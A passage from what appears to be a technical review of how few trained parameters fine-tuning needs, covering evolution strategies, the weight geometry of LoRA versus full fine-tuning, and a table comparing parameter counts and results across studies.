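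Evolution strategies can also work when none of the sampled changes improves the score, according to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026). Suppose the score changes by x − 10x² when the weights move by x along some direction. Moving by 1 lowers the score by 9, and moving by −1 lowers it by 11. The difference shows that the positive direction is uphill, and a small step of 0.05 that way raises the score by 0.025. A larger population helps only until it has averaged away enough noise to avoid the penalty from curvature, which the paper gives as the reason that 30 changes are enough. The success of evolution strategies is therefore not evidence that improving changes are common. RandOpt is the better test because it uses the changes themselves.

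### Equal scores with different weights

Nearly all these parameter counts come from comparing scores. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights instead and found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different singular value structure. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) draws a similar contrast between evolution strategies and GRPO. So a LoRA or TinyLoRA that matches full fine-tuning on a test has found a different solution, just as training in a random subspace does.

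### The counts side by side

No published count of free parameters for a model with a billion or more weights comes from training coordinates inside a trajectory subspace. Wei and colleagues came closest, but they extrapolated the coordinates instead of training them. The models with published counts are also small by current standards, and the largest in the table has 8 billion weights.

| Study | Model | Task | Source of directions | Numbers trained | Criterion and result |
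|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | RoBERTa-Large | MRPC | random, with a trained scale for each layer | 207 | reached 90% of the full score |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-base | MRPC | full run on the same task | 384, plus embeddings and head | near-equality: 84.31 against 84.46 |
| Kaushik and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | six GLUE tasks | LoRAs from other tasks | 12,000 | near-equality: 83.65 against 83.84 |
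| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | six maths benchmarks | pretrained weights, mixed at random | 13 | 66% of the improvement, with a doubtful baseline |
| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Math | six maths benchmarks | pretrained weights, mixed at random | 392 | 70% of the improvement |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, sampled | pretrained weights, mixed at random | 256 | 59% of the improvement from a large LoRA |
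| Kulkarni and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | GSM8K and MATH-500 | pretrained weights, mixed at random | up to 4 | change of at most 1.9 points |
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | GSM8K | pretrained weights on one side, learned on the other | 5.37 million | near-equality: 52.77 against 52.69 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Gemma-3, 4 billion weights | GSM8K, solutions as programs | learned (LoRA) | 1.49 million | reached a fixed training accuracy |
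| Thinking Machines | Llama-3.1-8B | maths, reinforcement learning | learned (LoRA) | 3 million | matched full fine-tuning |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | maths, reinforcement learning | first 75 steps of the same run | one per matrix, extrapolated | near-equality: 71.6 against 71.5 |
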